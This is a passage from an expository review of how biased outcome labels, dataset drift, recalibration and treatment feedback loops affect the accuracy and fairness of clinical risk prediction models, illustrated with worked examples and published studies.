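Counting chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of need, because the count depends on diagnoses and probably misses more illness in people who see doctors less often. The 26.7% figure may therefore still be too low. But laboratory results support the main finding, because Black patients also had higher blood pressure and worse diabetes control than White patients with the same score. The right outcome also depends on the programme's aim. Predicted spending would be a reasonable guide if the only aim were to find expensive patients.

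### When extra predictors do harm

A developer who has to keep using a flawed outcome can sometimes reduce the damage by removing predictors. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) used a synthetic version of the same hospital data to train two models that predict spending. One used all 150 predictors, and the other used 128, leaving out past spending and demographic information such as race. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model found more patients who would have at least three chronic conditions the next year and selected more Black patients.

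This happens because a predictor can be related differently to the recorded outcome and the true one. Suppose two patients are equally ill today, but one spent much more on care last year, which may mostly reflect better access to doctors. The higher spending predicts higher spending next year but not greater need, so a model that uses it ranks that patient above the other even though they are equally ill. Including race can cause similar harm, because the model can learn that Black patients cost less than equally ill White patients and give Black patients lower scores.

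Zanger-Tishler and colleagues consider an outcome Y, a recorded stand-in Y′, a set of predictors X and an extra predictor Z that enters the model linearly. They prove that leaving Z out gives more accurate predictions of Y if, on average among patients with the same X, Z is correlated with Y′ but is either uncorrelated with Y or correlated with it in the opposite direction. If Y′ differs from Y only by random noise, extra predictors generally still help. The rule is hard to apply because a developer can calculate Z's correlation with Y′ but usually has to guess its correlation with Y.

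### A diagnosis requires a visit to the doctor

A diagnosis is closer to the true outcome than spending is, but patients still have to see a doctor to get one. Around 30% of people in England with type 2 diabetes or high blood pressure are undiagnosed, according to figures cited by Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026) in *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*.

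The American survey behind the diabetes screening example includes both a blood test and a question about whether a doctor has ever diagnosed diabetes, so researchers can use it to measure the effect. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues trained a model to predict only doctors' diagnoses from age, body mass index, and race and ethnicity. They then compared its predictions with a fuller outcome that counted anyone with either a diagnosis or a blood test showing diabetes.

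The model inevitably underestimated risk in every group, because the fuller outcome includes every diagnosed case and adds others. More importantly, the error was larger for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients than for White patients, so people with the same score had different true risks. Including race had removed the systematic errors when the researchers trained the model on the fuller outcome, but it did not prevent them here because it could only help the model predict who gets a diagnosis. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest that unequal access to care partly explains the disparity, citing evidence that Black patients see primary care doctors less often than White patients with similar health.

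### Outcomes that are doctors' decisions

Some models predict what a doctor will decide. In the Boston adult emergency data, doctors admitted White patients on 37,098 of 95,609 visits (39%) and Black patients on 5,727 of 41,944 visits (14%). *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* treats those admissions as the true outcome when it measures calibration and missed cases.

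Part of the gap probably reflects need. Admitted patients were 12 years older on average than those sent home, and Black and White patients may differ in age. Black Americans also make more use of emergency departments, possibly for problems that other people take to a family doctor. But doctors may also have been more willing to admit a White patient than an equally ill Black patient. Calibration can't separate these explanations. The records would show a 14% admission rate for Black patients if 14% of their visits required a bed and doctors admitted all of those patients, or if 20% required a bed and doctors sent three in ten of those patients home. A model that predicted 14% on average would be calibrated to the records in both cases.

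The false-negative rate also fails to detect bias in the recorded outcome. A Black patient whom doctors wrongly sent home counts as a correct negative if the model gave a low score. When the algorithms in the Boston study reduced false negatives, they found more of the patients whom doctors had chosen to admit.

Whether this bias matters depends on how the hospital uses the model. A bed manager wants to know how many patients doctors will admit tonight, and for that purpose admission is the right outcome even if the decisions are unfair. If a doctor reads the same score as a measure of how much a patient needs a bed, past inequality in admissions can affect the doctor's decision. That would be deployment bias in the strict sense, because the hospital would be using the model for a problem it was not built for. To estimate how much of the gap between groups reflects need, the hospital could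 follow up the patients it sent home and compare deaths and emergency returns among those who seemed equally ill.

### Outcomes seen only in patients who had a test

Developers often define a disease by a laboratory result and count everyone without a result as healthy. Many sepsis models work this way, according to Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*. In their notation, y is 1 for a patient with the disease and t is 1 for a patient who had the test. If the test is accurate, the recorded outcome is

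ỹ = y × t

so a patient with the disease and no test has a recorded outcome of 0.

Doctors may test one group less often than another at the same level of risk, which Chang and colleagues call undertesting. Comparing overall testing rates won't always detect it. If doctors test 30% of each group but one group is sicker, they may be undertesting the sicker group. Overall rates can also differ for good reasons, such as a real difference in risk.

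Nazer and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that directs cancer screening to communities with high cancer rates. Communities with more screening have more recorded cancer, so the model would send them still more screening. Chang and colleagues describe the same feedback in individual patient care. A model trained on an undertested group gives its patients low scores, doctors respond by ordering fewer tests, and the next records contain even fewer cases.

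Undertesting doesn't always make a model rank one group worse than another. Chang and colleagues prove that it causes no gap in ranking if the groups have the same mix of predictors and the same risk for any given set of predictors, because the model can't distinguish them. Under stronger assumptions, there is also no gap if doctors undertest only the lower-risk group. These results apply only to ranking, and the predicted probabilities can still be too low for everyone, as with the 10.4% in the example above.

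*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) notes that training the model only on patients who had the test can in principle recover the true risk but may not remove the bias. This approach fails when doctors choose whom to test based on something that isn't in the records. Suppose 100 patients have identical records, and a doctor tests the 20 who look unwell. Ten of those 20 have sepsis, as do two of the other 80, so the true risk is 12%. A model trained only on the tested patients predicts 50%, and one that counts the untested patients as healthy predicts 10%.

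In this example, counting untested patients as healthy gives the better estimate because the doctor chose well whom to test. If the doctor had tested 20 patients at random, on average 2.4 of them would have had sepsis. Training only on tested patients would then give the correct 12%, while counting the rest as healthy would give 2.4%. The better choice therefore depends on how doctors decide whom to test, which may differ between patient groups.

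### Estimating the missing cases

When nobody can observe the true outcome, a statistician can still calculate how incomplete the records would have to be to change a decision. In group B, where the recorded risk is 8%, the true risk exceeds a 10% threshold if the records capture less than 80% of cases. If doctors think the records capture between 60% and 90% of cases, the true risk is between 8.9% and 13.3%. This sensitivity analysis shows that the decision depends on the quality of the records as well as the model, though it doesn't settle whether to treat the group.

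Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues go further and estimate the missing diagnoses from the pattern of testing. Their method applies to diseases that get steadily worse. If doctors tend to diagnose one group at a later stage, they have probably been testing it less often at the early stage. The method has four steps:

1. Assume that each patient has no disease, early disease or late disease, and can move only towards the later stages.
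2. Use the dates and results of past tests to estimate how quickly the disease progresses and how often doctors test each kind of patient.
3. For each undiagnosed patient in a less-tested group, estimate the probability that doctors would have found the disease if they had tested that patient as often as a well-monitored reference group.
4. Fill in diagnoses at random according to those probabilities, and train an ordinary prediction model on the result.

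In simulations, an ordinary model predicted too few cases in the undertested group, with 1.34 observed cases for every one expected. Removing group membership as a predictor only reduced the ratio to 1.30, while the new method reduced it to 1.01. When the test missed 10% of early cases and 5% of late ones, contrary to the method's assumptions, the ratio was 1.20. When the disease progressed faster in the undertested group, the method overcorrected, and the ratio fell to 0.90. This second failure is a concern because late diagnosis can result from either fast progression or infrequent testing, and the method assumes that the disease progresses at the same rate in everyone.

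The researchers also applied the method to chronic kidney disease in 123,460 members of UK Biobank, 3,524 of whom received a diagnosis within five years. Diabetes had by far the largest effect on testing, multiplying the odds of a urine test in any six-month period by about 10. Women's odds of a test were 0.69 times those of men. Among people without diabetes, the ratio of observed to expected cases fell from 1.55 with an ordinary model to 1.01 with the new one.

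This is weaker evidence than the simulations because the "observed" cases included diagnoses that the method had filled in, so the new model was almost bound to match them. The result shows how large the correction would be if the assumptions were right, but the study had no independent measure of who really had kidney disease.

### An audit that tries to find the cause

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested an automated audit that is meant to identify whether a gap between groups comes from the model or from the recorded outcomes. It applies two checks to the disadvantaged group. The first replaces predictors that may stand in for group membership with values typical of a better-served group and measures how much the predictions change. The second measures whether predictions differ from recorded outcomes more than they do for other patients. The audit compares both results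 with those from a version of the data without such a problem, and attributes the gap to the source whose measure has risen more.

The researchers used synthetic patients, so they knew the right answer in each case. They simulated each of 16 diseases three times under each of three conditions: a fault in the model, errors in the recorded outcomes, and neither. The audit was right in all 144 simulations. The researchers then ran simulations that violated the audit's assumptions.

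| Condition | Blamed the model | Blamed the records | Found no material problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both causes present | 21 of 48 | 27 of 48 | 0 |
| Model at fault, but the audit checked the wrong predictors | 0 | 12 of 48 | 36 of 48 |

The audit could identify only one cause, so when both were present, its answer was at best half right. When it checked the wrong predictors, it never found the real cause and gave no warning that anything was wrong, so a hospital that got one of the 36 clean results would have had no reason to look further.

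Real hospitals have no version of their own data free of the problem to compare against. The second check may also miss underdiagnosis, because it looks for unusually large differences between predictions and records. In the example at the start of this section, the average difference is about 22 percentage points in group A and 15 in group B, because group B has fewer recorded cases and so fewer records that differ sharply from the predictions. The check would not flag group B, even though its records are worse. Roy and colleagues say that the audit should guide an investigation and not justify a correction on its own.

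### Testing a random sample

The most convincing check is to measure the true outcome in a random sample of patients, whatever their score and whether or not a doctor would have ordered the test. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend this when collecting the true outcome for everyone would cost too much, because even a sample too small to train a model can show which predictors to keep.

A random sample of 500 patients from group B would contain about 80 cases, giving an estimated risk of 16% with a 95% interval of roughly 13% to 19%. The whole interval is above the 10% threshold, so the hospital would know that the recorded 8% was wrong. A statistician could then recalibrate the model safely by fitting an intercept correction to the sample instead of the ordinary records.

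The method works less well for rare diseases. If the true risk were 2% and the records captured half the cases, 500 tests would find about 10. The interval would run from about 1% to 3.6%, so the sample could barely rule out the recorded figure of 1%. Refusals can also bias the result, because people who rarely see a doctor may be the least willing to take the test.

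## Does the correction last when patients, practice or treatment change?

A correction fitted to accurate outcomes suits the patients it was fitted on, but a hospital will use it on later patients, who may differ. Dataset shift is a change in patients, practice or records between a model's training data and the data it is later used on. A calibrated model stays calibrated under some shifts, but under others it needs a new intercept or has to be replaced. The most awkward shifts result from a model's own success, when doctors treat the patients it flags and prevent the predicted events.

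### Which changes can a new intercept repair?

Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of drift in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, a review that reports the views of an expert group at the UK medicines regulator. Covariate drift is a change in the mix of patients, as when a clinic starts to see older people. Target drift is a change in how common the disease is. Concept drift is a change in the relation between predictors and outcome, so that people with the same recorded characteristics come to have a different risk. They warn that several kinds can occur at once.

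*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) explains that how a change affects a model depends on whether the predictors are causes or effects of the outcome. Models of future illness mostly use causes, such as age and smoking. If the mix of patients changes but each kind of patient keeps the same risk, a model that is calibrated for every kind of patient stays calibrated in any mix, so it needs no correction. The number of people above the treatment threshold may still change, and so may the AUROC, because patients who resemble each other are harder to rank.

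Diagnostic models mostly use effects, such as the symptoms a disease produces. If the disease becomes more common but looks the same in those who have it, the model ranks patients as well as before, but its probabilities are wrong. By Bayes' rule, every patient's odds change by the same factor:

new odds = old odds × (odds of the new prevalence / odds of the old prevalence)

An intercept correction exactly fixes the miscalibration caused by a change in prevalence, provided the predictors keep the same distribution among patients with the outcome and among those without it. The correction multiplies every patient's predicted odds by the same factor. If prevalence rises from 10% to 20%, that factor is 2.25, so a predicted risk of 10% becomes 20% and one of 30% becomes 49%.

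A model is harder to correct when the relation between its predictors and the outcome changes. For example, a new drug might halve the risk of heart attack, but only in people with diabetes.

| | Patients | Old risk | New risk | Score after intercept correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With diabetes | 200 | 20% | 10% | 15.3% |
| Without diabetes | 800 | 5% | 5% | 3.7% |

The corrected scores add up to the right total of 60 events but are wrong for everyone. A separate correction for people with diabetes would fix them, but separate corrections for men and women would not, unless diabetes happened to coincide with sex.

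Van Amsterdam checked the theory against 1,170 later tests of 342 models for cardiovascular disease. As predicted, AUROC changed more between the original study and later ones for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones, with a variance about eight times as high. But only 16 tests were of diagnostic models, and the data included no calibration figures, so van Amsterdam could not test what the theory predicts about calibration, the part that matters most for recalibration.

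Real models also don't fit neatly into the two types. UTICalc uses both a risk factor, the child's history of infection, and an effect, the duration of the fever. A prognostic model can lose calibration if the new patients differ in something it leaves out. A new mix of patients can also expose errors that used to cancel out. If a model's predictions are too high for young patients and too low for old ones, the average prediction is right only for the original mix of ages. This may be part of what went wrong in the older of the two Singapore cohorts.

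Changes in measurement are easy to misclassify. Rotalinti and colleagues describe a software update to mammography equipment that tripled the share of women recalled by an unchanged AI system. After the update, the same pixel values corresponded to a different risk of cancer, so in practice the relation between predictor and outcome had changed along with the images. The paper lists the update as covariate drift because the women themselves had not changed.

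### Ten years of operations on American veterans

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, followed three models through a decade of such changes, using data on 1,739,666 operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) facilities. The models were random forests trained on operations from 2013 to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days. Their predictors came from a widely used American surgical risk calculator and did not include race or ethnicity. In 2013, 1.1% of operations were followed by death, 9.3% by readmission and 2.3% by pneumonia.

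From 2014 to 2023, the researchers compared two versions of each model every quarter. They left one version unchanged. For the other, they tracked the calibration curve and set an alarm for when calibration got worse. They then used a statistical test to choose whether to keep the model, correct the intercept, correct both the intercept and the slope, or fit a flexible curve. Each correction applied to all patients alike, as is usual when hospitals maintain models.

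| Outcome | Recalibrations | Effect on the whole population | Effect on gaps between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 2 | Calibration held steady, but accuracy did not recover | The specificity gap by sex grew more slowly |
| Readmission | 6 | Calibration and accuracy recovered, but sensitivity fell below its starting level | The specificity gap by sex returned to near its starting size |
| Pneumonia | 4 | Calibration held steady, but accuracy did not recover | Widening specificity gaps by race and sex remained, and the calibration gap by sex was larger than without updating |

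Updating improved performance in the population as a whole more than it reduced gaps between patient groups. It failed most clearly on the racial gap in pneumonia prediction, where specificity fell for both Black and White patients, but faster for Black patients. Recalibration improved specificity in both groups but did not close the resulting gap. Racial gaps in calibration were mostly stable for all three outcomes, with or without updating.

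Sensitivity for readmission likely fell because fewer people were flagged. The readmission rate had fallen to 7.3% by 2023, so the old model probably overestimated risk and flagged too many people. Lowering the scores while keeping the 2013 threshold of 8.8% would flag fewer, as happened with the malnutrition score at Mount Sinai.

Men had 1,580,989 of the operations and women 158,677, and this imbalance affects both the alarm and the correction. Before the pneumonia model was updated, its calibration got worse in men and stayed steady in women, so the gap between them narrowed. Recalibration then helped men more than women, leaving a wider gap than there would have been without it. The men's scores should still be corrected, but a narrowing gap is poor evidence that a model is working well.

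A shared correction can also harm the smaller group. Suppose a model comes to overestimate risk by 2 percentage points in men but remains accurate in women. If women are 9% of patients, a correction that gets the overall average right lowers everyone's score by about 1.8 points. Men's scores are then about 0.2 points too high and women's about 1.8 points too low.

The gaps between men and women in specificity and calibration need careful interpretation. Specificity was 9 to 12.5 points higher in women from the start, as expected in a lower-risk group, so a wider gap probably means that false alarms rose more among men. Calibration was measured with the integrated calibration index, which chance inflates in small samples. Each quarter had about 3,700 operations on women and 36,500 on men, so the error due to chance alone would be roughly three times as high for women. Once recalibration had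 removed most of the men's error, part of the remaining gap could have been due to chance.

Davis and colleagues call the study exploratory. They did not adjust for the many comparisons they made, and they had too few patients to examine racial groups other than Black and White. They also did not recalibrate each group separately, so the results show only the limits of maintaining one model for everyone.

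### Retraining in a new population

Retraining goes further than recalibration because it re-estimates how each predictor relates to the outcome. In *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility*, Naderalvojoud, Curtin and colleagues (2025) applied a Stanford model to 397,150 VA patients. The model predicts whether a patient will receive a new opioid prescription between 90 and 180 days after surgery, as 14.7% of the Stanford patients and 34.3% of the VA patients did.

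The AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.70, which a difference in prevalence alone would not have caused. A new intercept would have been enough to correct for prevalence, but the model also gave risks that were too low for low-scoring patients and too high for high-scoring ones, which an intercept can't fix. Retraining on VA data raised the AUROC to 0.82, a gain that no single recalibration of the old scores could have produced.

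Retraining did not remove the difference in performance between patients with and without opioid prescriptions in the year before surgery. Before retraining, the AUROC was 0.63 for those with prescriptions and 0.68 for those without. Naderalvojoud and colleagues report that gaps also persisted for Hispanic patients and people with severe illness. They suggest separate models for patients with and without earlier prescriptions.

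A lower AUROC among previously exposed patients doesn't necessarily mean bias, because earlier prescriptions help predict later ones, and patients who all have them are harder to tell apart. The researchers also report that the model needed a threshold of about 50% to be useful for exposed patients, against about 20% in the general cohort. That 50% is the threshold at which treating everyone has zero net benefit, which always equals the group's prevalence, so it mainly reflects that about half the exposed patients went on to receive more opioids. The underestimated risks in this group are better evidence of a problem.

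### When an update changes the answer

Frequent retraining has its own risks. In *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) studied 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes, most of them children. They used models to predict which weeks would have more than three episodes of very high blood sugar, each lasting at least three hours. They split each of four datasets into six batches by date and compared four ways of updating a model as new batches arrived. The table gives the average difference in sensitivity between groups, in percentage points.

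| Data used for each update | By sex | By age | By caregiver's education | By household income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (model unchanged) | 21 | 16 | 25 | 19 |
| Latest batch only | 13 | 17 | 20 | 19 |
| Random sample of all past data | 17 | 13 | 15 | 17 |
| All past data | 16 | 12 | 17 | 17 |

Training on all past data, or a random sample of it, raised the average AUROC from about 0.60 to 0.65 and usually gave smaller gaps between patient groups than leaving the model unchanged. Bilionis and colleagues conclude that training on only the latest batch consistently made disparities worse. Their averages only partly support this, because that method had the smallest gap by sex.

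They also measured how often an update reversed a prediction for the same person. Predictions were unstable by this measure for 5.4% of participants from lower-income households and 3.6% from higher-income ones, and for 5.2% of girls and 4.2% of boys. These differences amount to a handful of children. Still, AUROC can't detect these reversals. A family could hear that the coming week is high-risk before an update and low-risk after it, although nothing about the child had changed.

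### Why was the model wrong?

*Against reflexive recalibration* argues for finding the cause of miscalibration before recalibrating. In its hypothetical example, Hospital B finds that a cancer recurrence model developed at Hospital A is miscalibrated, and recalibrates it. The model was miscalibrated because the two hospitals' pathologists evaluate tumours differently, and whether the original or recalibrated version is better depends on the details.

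| Pathology practice | Model to use |
|---|---|
| Hospital A is typical and B is unusual | The original, in most places |
| Hospital B is typical and A is unusual | The recalibrated one, in most places |
| Both practices are common | Whichever matches the hospital's own practice |
| Three practices are common | One of three versions, matched to practice |
| Hospital A is typical and B is about to adopt its practice | The original, even at Hospital B |

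Suppose Hospital B's pathologists label some milder tumours high-grade. The original model predicts a 30% recurrence risk for high-grade tumours, but only 20% of those at Hospital B recur, so the hospital lowers the prediction to 20%. If its pathologists later adopt the usual grading standard, recurrence among high-grade tumours will rise to 30% and the corrected prediction will be too low.

The argument is weaker if Hospital B is merely unusual and plans to stay that way. Recalibration then benefits its own patients, and the corrected model causes harm only if other hospitals adopt it.

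Investigators found that a prostate cancer model underestimated risk in newer groups of patients partly because doctors had moved from taking six tissue samples to taking twelve, which finds more cancer. Another reason was that the original study recorded any family history of the disease, whereas clinics tend to note only striking cases, so a family history recorded in a clinic is a stronger sign of risk. Any hospital can use these findings without collecting new data, while a new intercept helps only the hospital that fitted it.

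The argument for routine local updating is that patients need accurate predictions before anyone can explain the errors. If a model predicts a 6% risk for people whose actual risk is 12%, a new intercept could correct the figure within days, while finding the cause might take years or never happen. Rotalinti and colleagues accept that nobody can yet say reliably how much each kind of drift contributes to a model's decline. Van Amsterdam thinks a model whose predictors include effects of the disease will probably always need recalibration in a new setting, because prevalence differs so much between settings.

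Routine updating also needs enough patients. About 5,000 American hospitals have an intensive care unit, and many of these units have fewer than five beds, too few to check a sepsis model locally. It is unclear what counts as local, since patients in London may differ more from those in north-east England than from those in Paris.

*Against reflexive recalibration* accepts recalibration once someone has looked into the cause, and considers even a partial explanation useful, so the two positions are closer than its title suggests. A reasonable compromise is to correct an error that is harming patients now, record the suspected cause, and recheck the correction when practice changes. However, a hospital has to rule out one particular cause before it lowers anyone's score.

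### When treatment hides the risk

Suppose a group of patients has a 16% risk of a heart attack without treatment. The model correctly predicts 16%, doctors treat everyone above 10%, and the treatment halves the risk, so only 8% of the group have a heart attack. A statistician who compares the model's predictions with the records concludes that it overestimates risk by a factor of two, and recalibrates it.

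| Period | Score | Treatment at a 10% threshold | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | Yes | 8% |
| 2 | 8% | No | 16% |
| 3 | 16% | Yes | 8% |

After recalibration the score is below the threshold, so treatment stops and the risk returns to 16%. The next recalibration restores the original score. Each update correctly estimates risk for the previous period, but the resulting change in treatment makes that estimate wrong for the next one. As a result, patients go untreated half the time.

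Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) analysed this process mathematically in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*. They assume that a higher score leads to more intervention and that intervention lowers risk, so each update moves the score in the opposite direction to the previous update. If the response to the score is strong enough, the scores eventually alternate between two values, as in the table. If it is weaker, they settle at a value that matches the risk after the intervention it prompts.

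Repeated recalibration can settle on a stable score and still leave patients worse off. Suppose doctors treat patients in proportion to their score, so that they treat 80% of those who score 16% and 50% of those who score 10%. In the first period, the score is 16% and the observed risk is 9.6%. Recalibration moves the score to 9.6%, then 12.2%, then 11.1%, until it settles at 11.4%. The model is now stable and calibrated, but more patients have heart attacks than in the first period because only 57% are treated, down from 80%.

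Whether to lower a model's risk scores depends on why patients are getting treatment. *Against reflexive recalibration* describes a model of heart disease and diabetes that overestimated risk in a later Australian study, when more people were taking statins and blood pressure drugs. The lower score is the right forecast if doctors will keep prescribing those drugs whatever the model predicts. But if doctors use the score to decide who should get the drugs, they need to know each patient's risk without treatment.

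A statistician can estimate that risk when the effect of the treatment is known. If a share c of patients receive it and it prevents a fraction r of events, then

risk without treatment = observed risk / (1 − c × r)

If everyone is treated and treatment prevents half of events, the formula converts an observed 8% back to 16%. It assumes that treated and untreated patients started at the same risk. More elaborate versions, which statisticians call prediction under intervention, adjust for recorded differences between the two groups but can't adjust for unrecorded ones.

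Liley and colleagues also suggest a hold-out set, a random sample of patients for whom nobody calculates the score. Their outcomes show the risk unaffected by the score, but these patients may miss treatment that would have helped them. Estimating a 16% risk to within 3 percentage points takes about 570 people. If none of them received a treatment that would have halved their risk, about 46 would have an avoidable heart attack.

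### When treatment reaches one group more than another

Treatment can also make two equally ill groups look different. In this example, both groups have a 16% risk without treatment and the same score, but more of group A's patients get the drug.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without treatment | 16% | 16% |
| Share who receive the drug | 90% | 30% |
| Observed risk | 8.8% | 13.6% |
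| Decision after recalibration by group | Stop treatment | Continue treatment |

The score was right for both groups, but the groups received the drug at unequal rates. An auditor would therefore find that the model overestimates risk by 82% in group A and 18% in group B, and might call it biased. Recalibrating by group hides the unequal treatment in the scores. It also takes treatment away from group A, whose risk goes back up to 16%, and does nothing for the 70% of group B who never received the drug.

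Using a single correction for everyone could be even worse. If group A makes up 90% of patients, the average observed risk is 9.3%, and recalibrating to that average puts both groups below the threshold. Group B then loses its treatment largely because the drug worked in group A. The formula above avoids both mistakes because it gives 16% for each group, but the hospital has to know what share of each group received the drug.

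### Predictions that make themselves true

In the cases so far, a high score led to more treatment. When doctors instead withhold treatment from patients with a poor outlook, retraining can make the model predict too low a chance of survival. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give the hypothetical example of a model used to decide who gets a machine that does the work of the lungs. Doctors offer it only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. The model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, who is refused the machine and dies. Retraining on such deaths lowers the prediction for similar patients to 0%, and nobody finds out whether improvements in the machine could have saved later patients.

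A model with good discrimination can still harm patients when it guides treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a cancer centre that gives radiotherapy only to patients with a good predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner but respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds it from those it would help.

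Suppose a centre treats all its patients with radiotherapy, and 60% of those with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing ones survive six months. The two groups are the same size. If the centre adopts the model and stops giving radiotherapy to the fast-growing group, six-month survival in that group falls from 40% to 25%. The model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.68 because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart.

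A useful model's AUROC can fall for the same reason. If half of patients have a 5% risk of a heart attack and half have a 16% risk, a treatment that lowers the higher-risk half to 8% also reduces the AUROC from 0.65 to 0.56. A hospital that judged the model by its AUROC might then withdraw it.

In the radiotherapy example, poor calibration does give a warning, since the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 25% survive. Recalibrating the model to predict 25% would remove the warning but leave the harmful policy in place. The same could happen to a group that has historically received poor care. An accurate model predicts worse outcomes for these patients, and doctors may take the prediction as a sign that treatment is futile. Recalibrating the model for each group would then fit it to the poor outcomes that follow.

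Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove more generally that if a model is perfectly calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then either the doctors treat the same patients as before, or they have changed treatment only where it has no effect. Losing calibration can therefore be a sign of benefit. The proof covers a simple setting with one yes-or-no predictor, where doctors previously treated everyone or nobody. It also concerns models that guide treatment, so a model used only to tell patients their outlook can stay calibrated and still be useful.

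### Watching a model that changes what it predicts

If a monitoring system compares all patients' scores with their outcomes, outcomes that treatment prevented will look like prediction errors. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) examines whether hospitals could monitor only the patients who received no extra treatment. These patients mostly have low scores, which makes measures such as AUROC misleading. Comparing observed with predicted risk at each level of the score works better, and is valid if doctors' treatment decisions depend only on the score and other recorded information that the monitoring takes into account.

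It can also detect changes when doctors choose whom to treat using signs that nobody records, as long as the resulting distortion stays constant. Suppose that among patients who score 16%, doctors recognise and treat a sicker half with a 24% risk, leaving an untreated half with a risk of 8%. If the untreated half's risk later rises to 12% while doctors choose patients in the same way, an alarm is justified. But the hospital should not recalibrate the score to 8%, because that was the risk of the untreated half and not the average for all patients who score 16%.

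Feng and colleagues keep a running total of departures from the expected pattern and raise an alarm when the total passes a limit. They tried this on a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The alarm went off for an unchanged version of the model during the COVID-19 pandemic, while a continually retrained version stayed calibrated.

As more patients in a group receive treatment, the approach takes longer to detect a change in that group's risk. In the example with unequal access to the drug, if each group had 1,000 patients, group A would have 100 untreated patients, with 16 expected heart attacks, and group B would have 700, with 112. A rise in risk would therefore show up much sooner in group B. To interpret the signal in either group, the hospital would need records of who received treatment as well as who became ill. Van Amsterdam and colleagues say regulators' monitoring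 plans mostly overlook these records in favour of predictive performance.

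## What happens when clinicians and hospitals act on the corrected score?

A correct score helps a patient only if somebody acts on it. If doctors act on high scores in men but dismiss them in women, which is deployment bias in the strict sense, recalibrating the model does not help the women. Guideline thresholds and shortages of places also affect how scores are used in decisions.

### A fixed threshold on an altered score

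Treatment guidelines set their thresholds on the assumption that a score of 10% means a 10% risk. A hospital that controls both its model and its threshold can change them together, as the Mount Sinai hospitals needed to do with their malnutrition score. A family doctor following a national guideline can't change the threshold, so any method that changes the meaning of a score also changes who gets treatment.

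In 2021 researchers measured this effect for statins, using records of 25,619 people from six American cohort studies. Guidelines at the time recommended that doctors consider a statin above a ten-year risk of 7.5% and a high-intensity statin above 20%. The researchers fitted an ordinary model that included race and sex, then recalibrated it separately for four groups: Black women, Black men, other women and other men. They also trained versions that penalised differences in error rates between these groups. The table gives the estimated true risk of test patients whose score was exactly at a threshold, using the penalised version that best equalised error rates.

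| Model | True risk at a score of 7.5% | True risk at a score of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.3% | 19.4% |
| Recalibrated by group | 7.6% | 20.0% |
| Penalised for unequal error rates | 4.2% | 43.6% |

The penalised model ranked patients almost as well as the ordinary one, with an AUROC of 0.822 against 0.827. At the lower threshold, it cut the standard deviation of the groups' false-positive rates from 9.4 percentage points to 5.4. But a doctor who followed the guideline would have offered statins to people whose risk was little more than 4%, and classed someone with a 40% risk as intermediate. The 43.6% estimate is imprecise (95% interval about 33% to 54%), but even the lower end is well above 20%.

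At a predicted risk of 7.5%, recalibration made the scores nearly right but widened the spread of false-negative rates across groups from 2.0 percentage points to 3.8. It did less well for individual groups at a predicted risk of 20%. Black men given that score before recalibration had a true risk of about 17%, while those given it afterwards had a true risk of about 27%. The recalibration sample had only 2,562 people across all four groups, and few of them were at high risk, so the correction was probably fitting noise.

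Average calibration was a poor guide to calibration at the thresholds. An earlier revision of the Pooled Cohort Equations had a smaller average error than the new ordinary model (0.5 points against 1.1), but its error at the 7.5% threshold varied much more between groups (a standard deviation of 1.8 points against 0.4).

American cardiologists have since replaced both the equations and the thresholds, and errors in predicted risk matter even more under the new ones. The penalised model's error of 3.3 points at the lower of the old thresholds would be larger than the 3% risk at which treatment now becomes reasonable. *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (2020) recommends using fairness measures to monitor a clinical model only when hospitals can interpret them in terms of the intervention the model leads to. The statin results support that advice,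 because a hospital that looked only at the gap in error rates would have preferred the penalised model.

A hospital could also leave the scores unchanged and set a different threshold for each group. Coots and colleagues worked out how this would affect lung cancer screening, using data from participants in an American screening trial and a threshold of 2%.

| Group | Share screened at 2% | Threshold that equalises screening rates | Share of cancers missed at 2% | Threshold that equalises missed cancers |
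|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 62% | 2.0% | 13% | 2.1% |
| Black | 74% | 2.6% | 10% | 2.3% |
| Asian | 35% | 1.2% | 28% | 1.3% |
| Hispanic | 36% | 1.2% | 44% | 1.1% |

Both kinds of equality would raise the risk threshold for screening Black patients. With equal screening rates, Black patients with a risk between 2% and 2.6% would lose a scan that should benefit them on balance. Asian and Hispanic patients with a risk between 1.2% and 2% would get scans even though the harms, such as needless biopsies, should outweigh the benefits. The loss to each person is small because these risks are close to the 2% threshold. The calculation assumes the model's estimates are correct in every group.

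### Four hundred places for eight hundred patients

Screening programmes can in principle scan everyone who qualifies, but many services have a fixed number of places. UC Davis Health in California, for example, uses a model to help find patients for its care managers by predicting each patient's risk of a hospital stay or emergency visit in the next 12 months. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* describes how the health system compared predicted with actual unplanned visits by race, gender and neighbourhood. This comparison can show which groups' risk the model underestimates, but the health system still has to decide who should go without when there are too few care managers.

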